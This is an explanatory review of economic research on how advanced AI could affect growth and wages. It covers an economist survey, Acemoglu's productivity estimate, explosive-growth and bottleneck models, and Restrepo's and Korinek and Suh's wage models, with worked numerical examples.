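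The policy questions give indirect evidence about whether economists expect a demand shortfall. They were asked about a universal basic income of $1,000 a month for every adult citizen, funded by a 15 percent tax on all goods and services. The median economist expected it to lower labor force participation by two percentage points and leave GDP growth in 2030 unchanged, even with rapid AI progress. In a demand shortfall, moving money to people who spend most of it should raise output. The typical economist therefore seems to expect the payments to discourage work, and not to expect a shortage of demand. Only 37 percent supported the policy, while 72 percent supported retraining for displaced workers.

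The forecasts don't depend on such new policies, either. When economists assumed rapid AI and none of the survey's six proposals, which also included a federal job guarantee and more generous unemployment benefits, their median growth forecast for 2030 was still 3 percent. But they could still assume support from existing benefits and the Federal Reserve. One economist reasoned that no US government could survive unemployment above 15 to 20 percent for long, so the government would have to separate people's incomes from their jobs.

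### What the experts disagree about

In *Forecasts of AI and Economic Growth* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham compared published predictions and concluded, "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." On this view, optimists and skeptics would make similar forecasts if they agreed on how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this with their scenarios and reached the opposite conclusion.

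They measured the total spread in the forecasts by its variance and divided it into parts. If $Y$ is the outcome, such as growth in 2030, and $R$ records whether the rapid scenario happens, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = E[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid R)] + \operatorname{Var}(E[Y \mid R])$$

The first term is the spread that remains once the scenario is known. The second is the spread that comes from not knowing which scenario will happen. Each term splits into the uncertainty of individual forecasters and the differences between them.

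| Source of the spread among economists | Growth, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about effects in a given scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about effects in a given scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Disagreement about the effects of AI accounts for more than fifty times as much of the spread in growth forecasts as disagreement about its arrival. But most of the spread comes from each economist's own uncertainty.

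The method could have produced a different result. In an invented example from Karger and colleagues, one of two forecasters gives the rapid scenario a 40 percent chance and the other gives it 10 percent, and both expect it to add several points to growth. Differences between scenarios account for 89 percent of the variance there.

The surveyed economists' disagreement about how likely the rapid scenario is has little effect on their overall growth forecasts, because they expect the scenario to change growth so little. A relatively optimistic economist gives it a 20 percent chance and a relatively skeptical one about 7 percent. If the scenario adds roughly one percentage point to growth, this difference changes their overall forecasts by only about 0.13 points. Their forecasts of growth under the rapid scenario differ much more, with the middle half ranging from 2.9 to 4.5 percent.

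This is good evidence against Cunningham's claim as it applies to these economists, but it doesn't settle whether the claim holds for more extreme forecasts. The rapid scenario has no upper limit, so two people can both assume it while one imagines AI that barely qualifies and the other imagines something far more capable. The calculation then counts their disagreement about AI as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues accept this objection but think the effect is small, because the written explanations described broadly similar technology.

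The economists who expect the most growth from rapid AI also expect the fewest people to work. Of the 59 who answered both questions, 15 forecast growth of 5 percent or more by 2030 in the rapid case. Their median forecast for participation in 2050 is 47 percent, against 58 percent among the others. These economists associate mass job losses with rapid growth, whereas in Citrini's memo such losses shrink the economy.

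### How economists arrive at small numbers

The modest forecasts in the survey resemble earlier estimates, most of them made in 2024. The best known is in Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), which estimated that AI would raise US total factor productivity by about 0.7 percent over ten years, or less than 0.1 percent a year.

His method relies on Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Suppose markets are efficient and industry $i$ becomes slightly more productive. The theorem gives the effect on the whole economy:

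$$\Delta \ln \text{TFP} \approx \sum_i \frac{\text{sales}_i}{\text{GDP}} \times \Delta \ln A_i$$

where $A_i$ is the industry's productivity. If an industry's sales equal 5 percent of GDP and it becomes 10 percent more productive, TFP rises by about 0.5 percent. Nothing else about the industry matters, to a first approximation. Acemoglu applied the same logic to tasks, so that the gain in TFP equals the share of tasks affected multiplied by the average cost saving on them.

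He took the share from research on which tasks language models could speed up. Those tasks made up about 20 percent of the economy, and he assumed that using AI would be profitable within ten years for about 23 percent of them. That leaves 4.6 percent of all tasks. He estimated the saving by averaging the results of two early experiments, on writing and customer support, which gave 27 percent of labor costs. Labor is a little more than half of the cost of these tasks, so the saving is about 14 percent of their total cost.

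$$0.046 \times 0.144 \approx 0.0066$$

The result is a gain of 0.66 percent over the decade. Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

Others used similar reasoning with different inputs. In *AI and Growth* (2024), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel assumed that companies could profitably automate more tasks, and estimated that AI would add 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points to annual TFP growth, up to eighteen times Acemoglu's figure. For the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, Filippucci, Gal and Schief estimated 0.25 to 0.6 points in *Miracle or Myth?* (2024). In their model, industries that AI hardly affects take up more of total spending as everything else gets cheaper, which holds back growth. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, projected in 2025 that AI would raise GDP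 by 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3.7 percent by 2075.

The surveyed economists' overall forecast is near the lower end of this range. They expect TFP growth in 2030 to be about 0.2 percentage points above the recent rate.

None of these calculations could have predicted a collapse. In Acemoglu's formula a cost saving always raises TFP, so the estimated effect can't be negative. TFP also leaves out idle workers, so a gain in it raises GDP only if the people whom AI replaces find other work. Citrini and its critics disagree mainly about whether they will, and the formula doesn't cover that.

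Hulten's theorem is also reliable only for small changes, because it treats each task's share of the economy as fixed, and large changes alter those shares. In the first section's example, a product needs equal amounts of machine work and human work. If machine work increases by 10 percent, the theorem predicts that output will rise by about 5 percent, which is almost exactly right whether the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 or 2. If machine work increases tenfold, the theorem predicts 3.2 times as much output, but the actual figure is 1.8 times with an elasticity of 0.5 and 4.3 times with an elasticity of 2.

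### The frozen-capability objection

Cunningham mainly objects that such estimates assume AI stays at one level of capability. Acemoglu used a customer support experiment that tested an assistant a company had introduced mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, and a writing experiment with the version of ChatGPT released in late 2022. His list of suitable tasks came from ratings made in early 2023. He used these inputs to project a decade ahead, so his result is better understood as the gain from gradually adopting the AI of the early 2020s than as a forecast for 2034.

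If AI could profitably take over half of all tasks and cut their cost by half, the same formula would give a gain of 25 percent. Spread over ten years, that is about 2.3 points of extra TFP growth a year, which would more than triple the recent rate. Hulten's theorem is not reliable for changes that large, but the calculation shows that the small result comes mostly from the assumptions about AI.

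Acemoglu's best defense is that companies adopt new tools slowly, so economists may be able to learn a lot about the first ten years from early models. That was reasonable in 2024, but it becomes less reasonable if AI improves faster than companies can reorganize around it, because a company that starts late can begin with a much better system.

The survey avoids this problem for 2030, since its scenarios specify how much AI improves by then, but only partly avoids it for 2050. Respondents had to guess how AI would develop over the twenty years after the scenarios end. One economist expected AI to reach the rapid level by 2050 in all three scenarios, while another expected it to level off. Their 2050 forecasts for the "slow" scenario therefore assume very different AI capabilities.

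### The scenarios compared with AI in late 2026

By late 2026, AI had passed some of the markers for 2030. The evaluation group METR estimates the length of the tasks that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The survey used METR's August 2025 figure, 2 hours and 17 minutes, to test what respondents knew about current AI. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), published in November, reported up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

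That is well beyond the slow scenario's marker of half of all eight-hour software jobs, but short of the moderate scenario's, which is almost all jobs of up to five days, or about 40 hours. METR's tasks also have answers that a computer can check, unlike many freelance jobs.

The slow scenario, in which AI rarely finds new solutions to hard problems, was out of date in mathematics within a year. In October 2026, OpenAI released manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). That looks more like the rapid scenario, at least in a field that needs no laboratory. These results don't involve robots, which the moderate and rapid scenarios both require. Many respondents had expected AI to advance faster at thinking than at physical work.

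Expectations may have started to shift before the survey closed. In February 2026, a separate panel of experts answered a shorter version of the survey. The median economist on that panel gave the rapid scenario a 20 percent chance, compared with 10 percent in the main survey. The panels had different members, so timing may not explain the whole gap. But the median forecast for growth in 2030 was 2.5 percent in both.

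Doubling that probability made so little difference because the economists expect only modestly faster growth in the rapid scenario, 3.3 percent in 2030 compared with 2.6 percent in the moderate one. If they ruled out the slow scenario and gave the other two equal chances, their forecast would rise from 2.5 percent to about 3 percent. To forecast explosive growth or a collapse, they would have to change their minds about what capable AI does to an economy.

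## Growth when machines can do all work: the models reviewed by Trammell and Korinek

Growth theory predicts much larger effects from full automation than the surveyed economists expect from rapid AI progress. During the industrial era, output per person has grown at a roughly constant rate, and labor's share of income has stayed roughly constant. Trammell and Korinek's review (*Annual Review of Economics*, 2026) finds that machines able to do all production would break both patterns, because adding capital would no longer bring diminishing returns.

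### From diminishing returns to steady growth

Suppose an economy has 100 units of capital (machines, buildings and other equipment) and produces 50 units of output a year. Each year, people save 30 percent of output and turn it into new capital, while 5 percent of the existing capital wears out. In the first year the economy adds 15 units of capital and loses 5, so its capital grows by 10 percent.

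If production needs workers and their number is fixed, output grows more slowly than capital. When capital earns a third of all income, roughly its share today, 10 percent more capital raises output by only about 3 percent, because there are no extra workers to use the extra machines. Output per unit of capital keeps falling, and growth stops when capital reaches about 520 units and output about 87. At that point, replacing worn-out equipment takes up all the savings, and only better technology can raise output further.

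Now suppose machines can do every task, including building more machines. The 110 units of capital produce 55 units of output, people save 16.5, and capital grows by another 10 percent. Output stays proportional to capital:

$$Y = AK, \qquad \dot K = sY - \delta K$$

Here $Y$ is output, $K$ is capital and $\dot K$ is its change per year. $A$ is output per unit of capital, $s$ is the saving rate and $\delta$ is the rate at which capital wears out. Dividing the second equation by $K$ gives the growth rate:

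$$g = sA - \delta = 0.3 \times 0.5 - 0.05 = 0.10$$

The economy grows by 10 percent a year for as long as these numbers hold, even without new technology or more workers. People can keep working alongside the machines, but their output becomes a tiny part of a total that doubles every seven years, so the labor share falls toward zero. Wages may rise or fall. Capital can eventually drive growth by itself even if machines are imperfect replacements for people, as long as the elasticity of substitution between them is above one.

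The 10 percent figure depends heavily on the inputs. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use values closer to the current US economy, in which investment is 20 percent of output and capital is worth 2.5 years of output. Those values make $A$ equal to 0.4, and the formula gives growth of only 3 percent. Today's capital also needs workers to produce that much output. Full automation therefore brings fast growth only if the machines that replace people are cheap and productive enough.

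Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, estimated that an AI that does the work of one person might cost about $15,000. They based this on the price of computing and a rough estimate of how much computation a human brain performs. At that price, their version of the model produces growth of 30 percent a year if people save at least 20 percent of output. If the brain performs ten times as much computation, which is within the range of expert estimates, people would have to save all output to reach that rate. They expect falling chip prices to make up the difference. At the rate they cite, prices halve every two and a half years, so a tenfold drop takes about eight years. But their estimate leaves out the cost of robots, which physical work would require.

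Better technology has a stronger effect in this economy than in one that depends on workers. If $A$ grows at a rate $g_A$, output grows at

$$g = g_A + sA - \delta$$

A higher $A$ now permanently raises the growth rate, instead of raising output once. If $A$ starts at 0.5 and improves by 2 percent a year, growth starts at 12 percent and passes 30 percent after about 40 years.

Natural resources could bring diminishing returns back, because the supply of land is fixed. Trammell and Korinek put the share of income that goes to natural resources at under 5 percent. If that share stays constant, long-run growth equals TFP growth divided by the share. With a 5 percent share and TFP growth of 1 percent, the economy would grow by 20 percent a year. Today the divisor is the two-thirds of income that doesn't go to capital, so the same TFP growth gives 1.5 percent with a constant population. If machines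 can't make up for a shortage of energy or minerals, the resource share will rise and growth will slow. Trammell and Korinek think that slowdown is far off, because people use energy less than one five-thousandth as fast as sunlight delivers it to the Earth.

### When AI also does the research

The equations so far treat technical progress as something that arrives at a fixed pace. In reality it takes research, and AI could do that too. Growth economists describe research with an idea production function, which relates the growth of technology to the effort that goes into it:

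$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = c\,\frac{R^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

$R$ is the amount of research and $c$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much progress speeds up when research increases. It is below one if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances.

When people do the research, $R$ can't outgrow the population for long. When machines do it, $R$ grows with the stock of capital. Better technology raises output, higher output pays for more machines, and more machines do more research. If production of goods still needs a fixed number of workers, capital grows in proportion to $A$, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. Growth keeps accelerating if

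$$\lambda > \beta$$

In the best-known estimate for the US economy, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues put $\lambda$ at about a third of $\beta$. If $\lambda$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 3, then when technology doubles, the economy can afford twice as much research, but new ideas are eight times as hard to find, so progress slows to a quarter of its earlier pace. On this estimate, automating research alone would not make growth explode.

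Automating research could cause a surge in growth. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if software became as efficient as the brain. That would roughly double the world's research workforce, and the stock of chips has been doubling about every ten months.

The fields that matter most for AI also seem to have better returns than the economy as a whole. Trammell and Korinek derive a $\lambda$-to-$\beta$ ratio of about 5 for computer chips and above 1 for software. These ratios may be too high, because the calculation attributes all progress to the field's own researchers, including any that came from ideas developed elsewhere. In *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, the research organization Forethought gave the loop based on better software a roughly 50 percent chance of sustaining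 accelerating AI progress by itself, the one based on better chip designs 65 percent, and the one based on producing more chips 80 percent. Those odds are about AI capabilities, which could improve quickly without GDP keeping pace.

Automating production makes the condition easier to meet. Let $\alpha$ be capital's share of income in the production of goods, which rises as machines take over tasks. With an elasticity of one and fully automated research, growth keeps accelerating if

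$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\alpha} > \beta$$

With Bloom's ratio of one third, $\alpha$ must exceed two thirds, about double its current value. If machines do all production, $\alpha$ is one and the condition holds no matter how hard ideas are to find.

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In the first, the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite on any given date. This happens when machines do all production and technology improves at a steady pace. In the second, which can happen when machines do all research, output becomes infinite by a fixed date. In a simple case, each doubling of technology takes half as long as the one before, so if the first takes 20 years and the next takes 10, infinitely many doublings fit within 40 years. No real economy can produce an infinite amount, so the model must stop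 applying before that date.

### Bottlenecks

Aghion and colleagues also explain why growth might not explode even if machines do almost everything. They assume an elasticity of substitution below one between tasks, so bottlenecks limit total output. In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. The automated share of tasks approaches 100 percent, yet growth stays steady and workers still earn about two thirds of all income. Machine-made products get so cheap that people spend a smaller part of their income on them, as has happened with food.

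In the first section's example, with two equally weighted tasks and an elasticity of one half, even unlimited machine work on one task could only double output. Jones and Tonetti give the general formula. If a group of tasks accounts for a share $x$ of total cost and the elasticity is $\sigma$, unlimited output of those tasks multiplies total output by

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-x}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

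Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP, so with an elasticity of one half, unlimited software would raise GDP by about 2 percent. Jones and Tonetti also consider the case where AI performs half of all paid work, about a third of the economy, in unlimited amounts. GDP would then rise by 50 percent with an elasticity of one half, but by less than 20 percent with their preferred value of 0.3.

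Their best evidence for a low elasticity comes from computers. A chip holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s, but the share of business income spent on computing equipment fell from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. If computers could easily replace other inputs, companies would have spent a growing share on them as they got cheaper. But future AI may be a much closer substitute for people than past computers were.

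The formula also assumes that people the machine replaces don't move to the remaining tasks. In the two-task example, if people originally did both tasks and then all work on the second, output quadruples. Erdil and Besiroglu allow for such moves and find that, with an elasticity of one half, unlimited machine work on 90 percent of tasks would raise output a hundredfold, compared with tenfold if nobody moved. At 30 percent growth a year, output takes about 18 years to rise a hundredfold, so a faster transition would count as explosive growth even though people still did a tenth of the tasks.

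Jones and Tonetti measured past automation and simulated two futures to estimate how quickly bottlenecks might disappear. If AI continues the historical pattern of US business, annual growth rises from about 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040 and output becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. If they must, growth eventually slows to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. They suggest that people may still be needed for decades to care for a confused dementia patient at night or run a kindergarten class.

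The historical measurements are weak. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far companies had automated them in different years. They conclude from its answers that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers in US business as a whole. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT estimated, that minimum drops to 0.1 points. The slow simulation is therefore more an illustration of how bottlenecks work than a forecast.

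### The 13 percent threshold

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest recent argument that growth could explode despite bottlenecks. Anton Korinek, one of its four authors, also co-wrote the review and now works at the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. The paper models research in several fields that benefit from one another's discoveries. For example, better chips speed up AI research, and better AI speeds up research in every other field.

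In a column about the paper, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, they report that if AI automated every sector equally, it would need to take over only 13 percent of tasks to make growth explosive. Automating 8 percent would double long-run growth. Automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods, because the difficulty of finding new ideas has risen much more slowly in chip research than elsewhere.

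The 13 percent figure assumes an elasticity of one, which rules out bottlenecks. Without them, AI can make up for a shortage of human work in one task by doing more of another. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this and consider bottlenecks an important part of the economics of AI. Just above the threshold, growth can still take many decades to explode. In a separate simulation, which also leaves out bottlenecks, output becomes infinite within six years when AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors.

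Trammell and Korinek's answer to the bottleneck argument is that if AI keeps taking over new tasks quickly enough, the set of tasks left to humans shrinks before it can hold growth back.

Jones and Tonetti's own model supports this. In their main version, the share of tasks that people do shrinks toward zero without reaching it, and growth explodes if automation is fast enough. Their numbers imply that this happens when machines take over more than about 1.75 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. They estimate the rate at 1.7 percent for US business as a whole and 4 percent for the computer industry. The two teams therefore agree that fast automation can overcome bottlenecks. The open questions are how fast AI will take over new tasks and whether any essential task will stay human for good.

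### The odds of explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about even odds that AI will automate most work and cause explosive growth by 2100. They define explosive growth as a year in which world output is at least 30 percent above its highest previous level, so that a rebound from a crash doesn't count. A 2021 report by Tom Davidson gave a 30 percent probability of explosive growth this century, assuming someone develops sufficiently advanced AI.

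Even odds of 30 percent growth are hard to reconcile with the survey's forecasts, in which the median economist expects 3.5 percent with rapid AI progress. Part of the gap arises because the survey's rapid scenario falls short of full automation and its forecasts end in 2050. The rest is a disagreement about bottlenecks, regulation and the speed of adoption. Erdil and Besiroglu consider it unlikely that regulation will prevent explosive growth, because the gains from allowing AI would be so large and preventing it would require every major country to hold back for decades. They also warn against much confidence in their estimate, because they are applying growth models to conditions nobody has observed.

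Recent economic data give little support to either side. Trammell and Korinek note that growth hasn't accelerated, capital still doesn't easily replace labor, and any rise in capital's share of income has been modest. They add that if AI first automates its own development, official statistics would show little before growth took off.

### Which of these models allow output to fall

Trammell and Korinek summarize twelve long-run scenarios. AI raises growth in eleven of them and could raise or lower it in the twelfth, which comes from models where companies do research to gain a temporary monopoly. In these models, faster innovation also reduces the reward for inventing, because competitors make each invention obsolete sooner. Aghion and colleagues analyze a version in which innovation takes two steps and AI speeds up only one of them. Investors then put less into the step that still needs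 people, and growth can slow or even stop, though output does not fall.

In the equation for a fully automated economy, output shrinks if people save too little to replace worn-out capital. With $A$ at 0.5 and $\delta$ at 0.05, that happens when the saving rate is below 10 percent. Trammell and Korinek briefly cite models in which saving falls because retirees, who spend rather than save, own most of the capital. They argue that saving can't fall fast enough to prevent accelerating growth as long as technology keeps improving, because the rising return on capital gives people a strong reason to delay spending. But their proof assumes an investor who plans over an unlimited future, so it doesn't cover economies in which each generation has to save out of its own wages.

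Trammell and Korinek mention a complete end to economic activity only in their conclusion, as a possible result of losing control of AI, and no equation in their review describes it. But bottlenecks would make damage to an economy worse, as Charles Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), using the example of someone hacking the financial system with AI. In the two-task example, losing 90 percent of one task cuts total output by 82 percent. An attack or accident that disabled an essential service could therefore cause output to collapse if nobody could restore the service for a long time.

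### Why a demand shortfall cannot occur

None of these models can produce the kind of slump that Citrini described, because their equations don't allow for unsold goods or idle machines. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, every unit of output goes to consumption, investment or research, and investment is always 20 percent of output. Aghion and colleagues require the labor used in all tasks to add up to the whole workforce, so a person who loses one task to a machine immediately starts another. Wages and the price of capital adjust until companies want to use every worker and every machine.

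Unemployment alone would not turn the gains from automation into losses. If the workers the machine replaces in the two-task example stay idle, output doubles rather than quadruples, provided someone buys it.

The effect of higher saving depends heavily on that condition. In the toy economy of the first section, a rise in desired saving from 38 to 59 percent of income caused a slump if investment didn't rise too. In the equation for a fully automated economy, with $A$ at 0.5, all of the extra saving becomes machines, so the same rise in saving increases growth from 14 to 24.5 percent a year.

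## Wages when machines can do all work: Restrepo's model and its critics

Wages can fall every year even in an economy that grows by 20 percent a year. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, works out what people would earn if computers could do every job. He finds that wages would stop following output and settle at the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker, and that labor's share of income would fall toward zero. He also concludes that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AI, but his critics dispute this.

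### Work that growth depends on

Restrepo assumes that computers can do any useful work if they have enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power keeps growing without limit. He calls the knowledge of how to do all work this way artificial general intelligence (AGI). He includes therapists' work because he supposes that enough computing power could make up for the missing human touch, though perhaps at a prohibitive cost.

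Restrepo then divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. Output cannot keep growing unless the amount of bottleneck work also grows or its price rises without limit. Likely examples are producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount forever without holding back growth or becoming extremely expensive. He suggests hospitality, crafts, customer support and perhaps academic economics as examples.

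In Restrepo's model, computers eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. The number of workers is fixed, so an essential task that only people did would hold back everything else, and its price would rise until automating it was worthwhile. Supplementary work creates no such pressure, and people may keep doing some of it. Fortune (2026) said the paper argues that most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough. Restrepo presents that only as a possibility, and his model also limits the pay for such work.

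### A wage set by computing power

Once computers do all the bottleneck work, and leaving supplementary work aside, output is

$$Y = A\left(Q + \sum_s c_s H_s\right)$$

$Q$ is the supply of computing power, $H_s$ is the number of workers with skill $s$, and $c_s$ is the computing power it takes to replace one of them. $A$ is the output that one more unit of computing power produces. People and computers now simply add up, so hiring a worker is the same as having $c_s$ more units of computing power, and a competitive employer pays

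$$w_s = A\,c_s$$

Suppose a town has 100 workers, replacing each worker takes 10 units of computing power, and each unit produces $2 of output an hour. Every worker then earns $20 an hour, however many computers the town has.

| Units of computing power | Output per hour | Hourly wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $4,000 | $20 | 50% |
| 9,000 | $20,000 | $20 | 10% |
| 99,000 | $200,000 | $20 | 1% |

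The wage stays the same as the town adds computers. The town spreads them over all its essential tasks, so each new unit still adds $2 and the wage doesn't fall. It doesn't rise either, because no task depends on people anymore.

In this model, the jobs left to people are those that pay too little to be worth automating. A musician who can do no other work would also take 10 units to replace, but her playing is worth only $15 an hour. The same 10 units produce $20 elsewhere, so nobody automates her job, and she earns $15.

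Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between $10^{15}$ and $10^{18}$ operations a second, while all existing computers together perform about $10^{21}$. At the low estimate, eight billion brains have about 8,000 times the capacity of the computers. If the stock of computing power doubled every ten months, as the stock of Nvidia chips has recently, computers would match the brains' combined capacity in about 11 years, or 19 years at the high estimate. After that, the labor share could be at most half, and it would soon halve about every ten months. This calculation assumes that by then, AI software can do all bottleneck work as efficiently as the brain.

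It also assumes that computing power keeps growing at that pace. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt this in *Discussion*, a published comment on the paper. Ordinary processors' performance per dollar improved by 48 percent a year between 1994 and 2004 but by only 8 percent a year between 2008 and 2013. AI chips have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. If chips and software both stop improving, ten times the computing power will cost about ten times as much.

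### The comparison behind the good news

Restrepo argues that AGI can't reduce workers' total pay below its earlier level. If it did, a representative group of workers could move to a zone without AGI, produce what they used to produce, and earn their old wages. That would raise total output, which is impossible because competitive markets already maximize it.

Thompson and colleagues call the benefit to workers "much less assured". Restrepo compares full automation with an economy with no automation, but today's workers already have machines that do part of the work and make the rest more valuable.

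The two-task example from the first section shows how much this matters. Suppose there is one unit of human labor and ten units of machine work, and machines can do only one of the tasks at first but later can do both.

| | Output | Workers' total pay |
|---|---|---|
| No machines | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Machines do one task, people do the other | 1.8 | 1.65 |
| Machines can do both tasks | 5.5 | 0.5 |

The last step triples output and cuts pay by 70 percent. Restrepo's result still holds, because workers earn no less than they did without machines. But they lose everything they gained from being the only ones who could do the second task.

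In Restrepo's model, how suddenly workers lose pay depends on whether computing power or software is holding back automation. If the software exists but computing power is scarce, firms automate a worker's last task only when she costs as much as the computers that would replace her, so her pay doesn't drop suddenly. If computing power is plentiful and only the software is missing, everyone with a given skill can take a pay cut as soon as AI can do their last task.

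Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture, because tasks differ greatly in how much computing power they need. They cite an estimate that people would remain cheaper than computer vision for decades in tasks it can already do, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

### When wages peak

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model the path to full automation in more detail. They rank tasks by complexity, defined as the computing power each requires, and let machines take over increasingly complex tasks. Either machines or people can do an automated task, but only people can do the rest. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, so production needs all of them.

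Automation affects wages in two ways. It raises output by using plentiful machines in place of scarce workers, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. It also crowds workers into fewer tasks, which makes each worker less valuable. With a fixed stock of machines, wages first rise and then fall. They lose their premium completely once the automated share of tasks reaches

$$\frac{K}{K+L}$$

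where $K$ is the stock of machines and $L$ is the number of workers. With ten units of machines per worker, that happens at 91 percent. In one of their examples, with an elasticity of 0.2, wages climb until machines do about 83 percent of tasks and then drop by about 85 percent before automation reaches 91 percent. Workers in such an economy would have had every reason to think that automation was good for them.

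Building more machines delays the turning point, because it makes labor scarce again. Korinek and Suh simulate this race under four assumptions about automation.

| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise roughly in line with output |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
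| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, then a long tail | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

Output grows by about 2 percent a year under business as usual and by 18 percent a year once the economy reaches full automation. The parameters imply that the wage falls by 64 percent, from about 1.40 units of output at the start to 0.50 after a collapse.

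If some tasks always remain for people, a simple rule determines the long-run result. Let $a$ be the fraction of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, $g$ the growth rate of a fully automated economy, and $\sigma$ the elasticity between tasks. Wages then grow at

$$\frac{a}{1-\sigma}\ \text{ if } a \le (1-\sigma)g, \qquad \frac{g-a}{\sigma}\ \text{ if } (1-\sigma)g < a \le g$$

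Wages collapse if $a$, the share of remaining tasks that machines take over each year, is greater than $g$, the rate at which the economy can build machines. With Korinek and Suh's values, an elasticity of one half and $g$ of 18 percent, wages grow fastest when $a$ is 9 percent and collapse when it is above 18 percent.

Jones and Tonetti's estimate of the pace of automation in the computer industry, the fastest they measured, was 4 percent a year. By this rule, wages would grow by 8 percent a year at that pace. But with the previous section's inputs, which are closer to the current US economy, $g$ is only 3 percent, and the same pace of automation makes wages collapse. The outcome therefore depends as much on how quickly the economy can build machines as on how quickly AI improves.

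A government could also slow automation. In the baseline AGI scenario, a planner who cares only about wages starts slowing automation in year 14, and wages keep growing from then on. The lost output is small at first but eventually approaches 100 percent of what the economy could have produced. Korinek and Suh also find that wages can start growing again after a collapse if AI speeds up research, because better technology raises what every worker and machine produces.

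Their figure for the wage after a collapse is less reliable than the mechanism. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* (2025), Philip Trammell, who wrote the growth review with Korinek, calls their calculation of a low final wage misguided. Economists can turn today's production function into one with perfect substitution in many equally reasonable ways, he notes, and these give different final wages.

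### What comparative advantage guarantees

Economists often answer fears about wages with comparative advantage, the principle that people gain by specializing in whatever they give up least to produce. In Albrecht's example, AI is 100 times as good as people at coding and 10 times as good at in-person care. To provide the care a person could provide in one hour, the AI gives up coding that would take a person ten hours. A person who provides the same care gives up only one hour of coding. People should therefore provide the care, even though AI is better at both tasks.

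This proves that people have something worth trading, but it doesn't establish how much they will be paid. Suppose the AI costs $1 an hour to run and can do 10 hours' worth of human care in that time. Nobody will then pay a human carer more than 10 cents an hour, which is still ten times what she could earn by coding. Albrecht accepts that wages may fall in such tasks, and thinks the lower wage is what makes people competitive.

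People would also share care work with AI. Restrepo notes that when a large country trades with a small one, the large one may produce both goods and set their relative price. AI would be the large country, because a growing economy needs more care than a fixed number of people can provide.

Whether 10 cents an hour is a disaster depends on prices. If AI is also at least ten times as productive as a human farmer, and land is free, then food that takes a person an hour to grow costs 10 cents or less, so the carer can eat as well as if she farmed for herself. But land isn't free, and AI's owners may want it for other uses, so food could cost more.

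### Scarce land and plentiful capital

Matthew Barnett, writing for the research group Epoch AI, argues in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) that AGI acts like a huge increase in the number of workers. If the supply of land and energy can't grow with them, each worker has less to work with and produces less. In earlier centuries, population growth kept wages near subsistence in this way, but wages couldn't stay below what a person needs to survive, because the workforce would shrink. AI workers remove that limit, since if they need less energy than a person, competition can push wages below the cost of food.

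Barnett puts the chance of this at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100 years. In the near term, he worries more about a shortage of equipment, since it's much harder to double the railroad network than the supply of chips. He expects better technology to outweigh both shortages for many years, but he thinks it can't do so forever, because even 1 percent annual progress would multiply productivity by about $10^{129}$ over 30,000 years.

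His production function shows how strong the effect of land is. If natural resources receive a constant share $r$ of income, and workers (human or AI) and equipment both increase $n$-fold, wages are multiplied by

$$n^{-r}$$

With a resource share of 5 percent, a thousandfold increase lowers wages by 29 percent, which a 41 percent improvement in technology's productivity would offset. A millionfold increase halves wages. At today's resource share, scarce land alone is therefore a weak reason to expect wages to fall below subsistence within 20 years.

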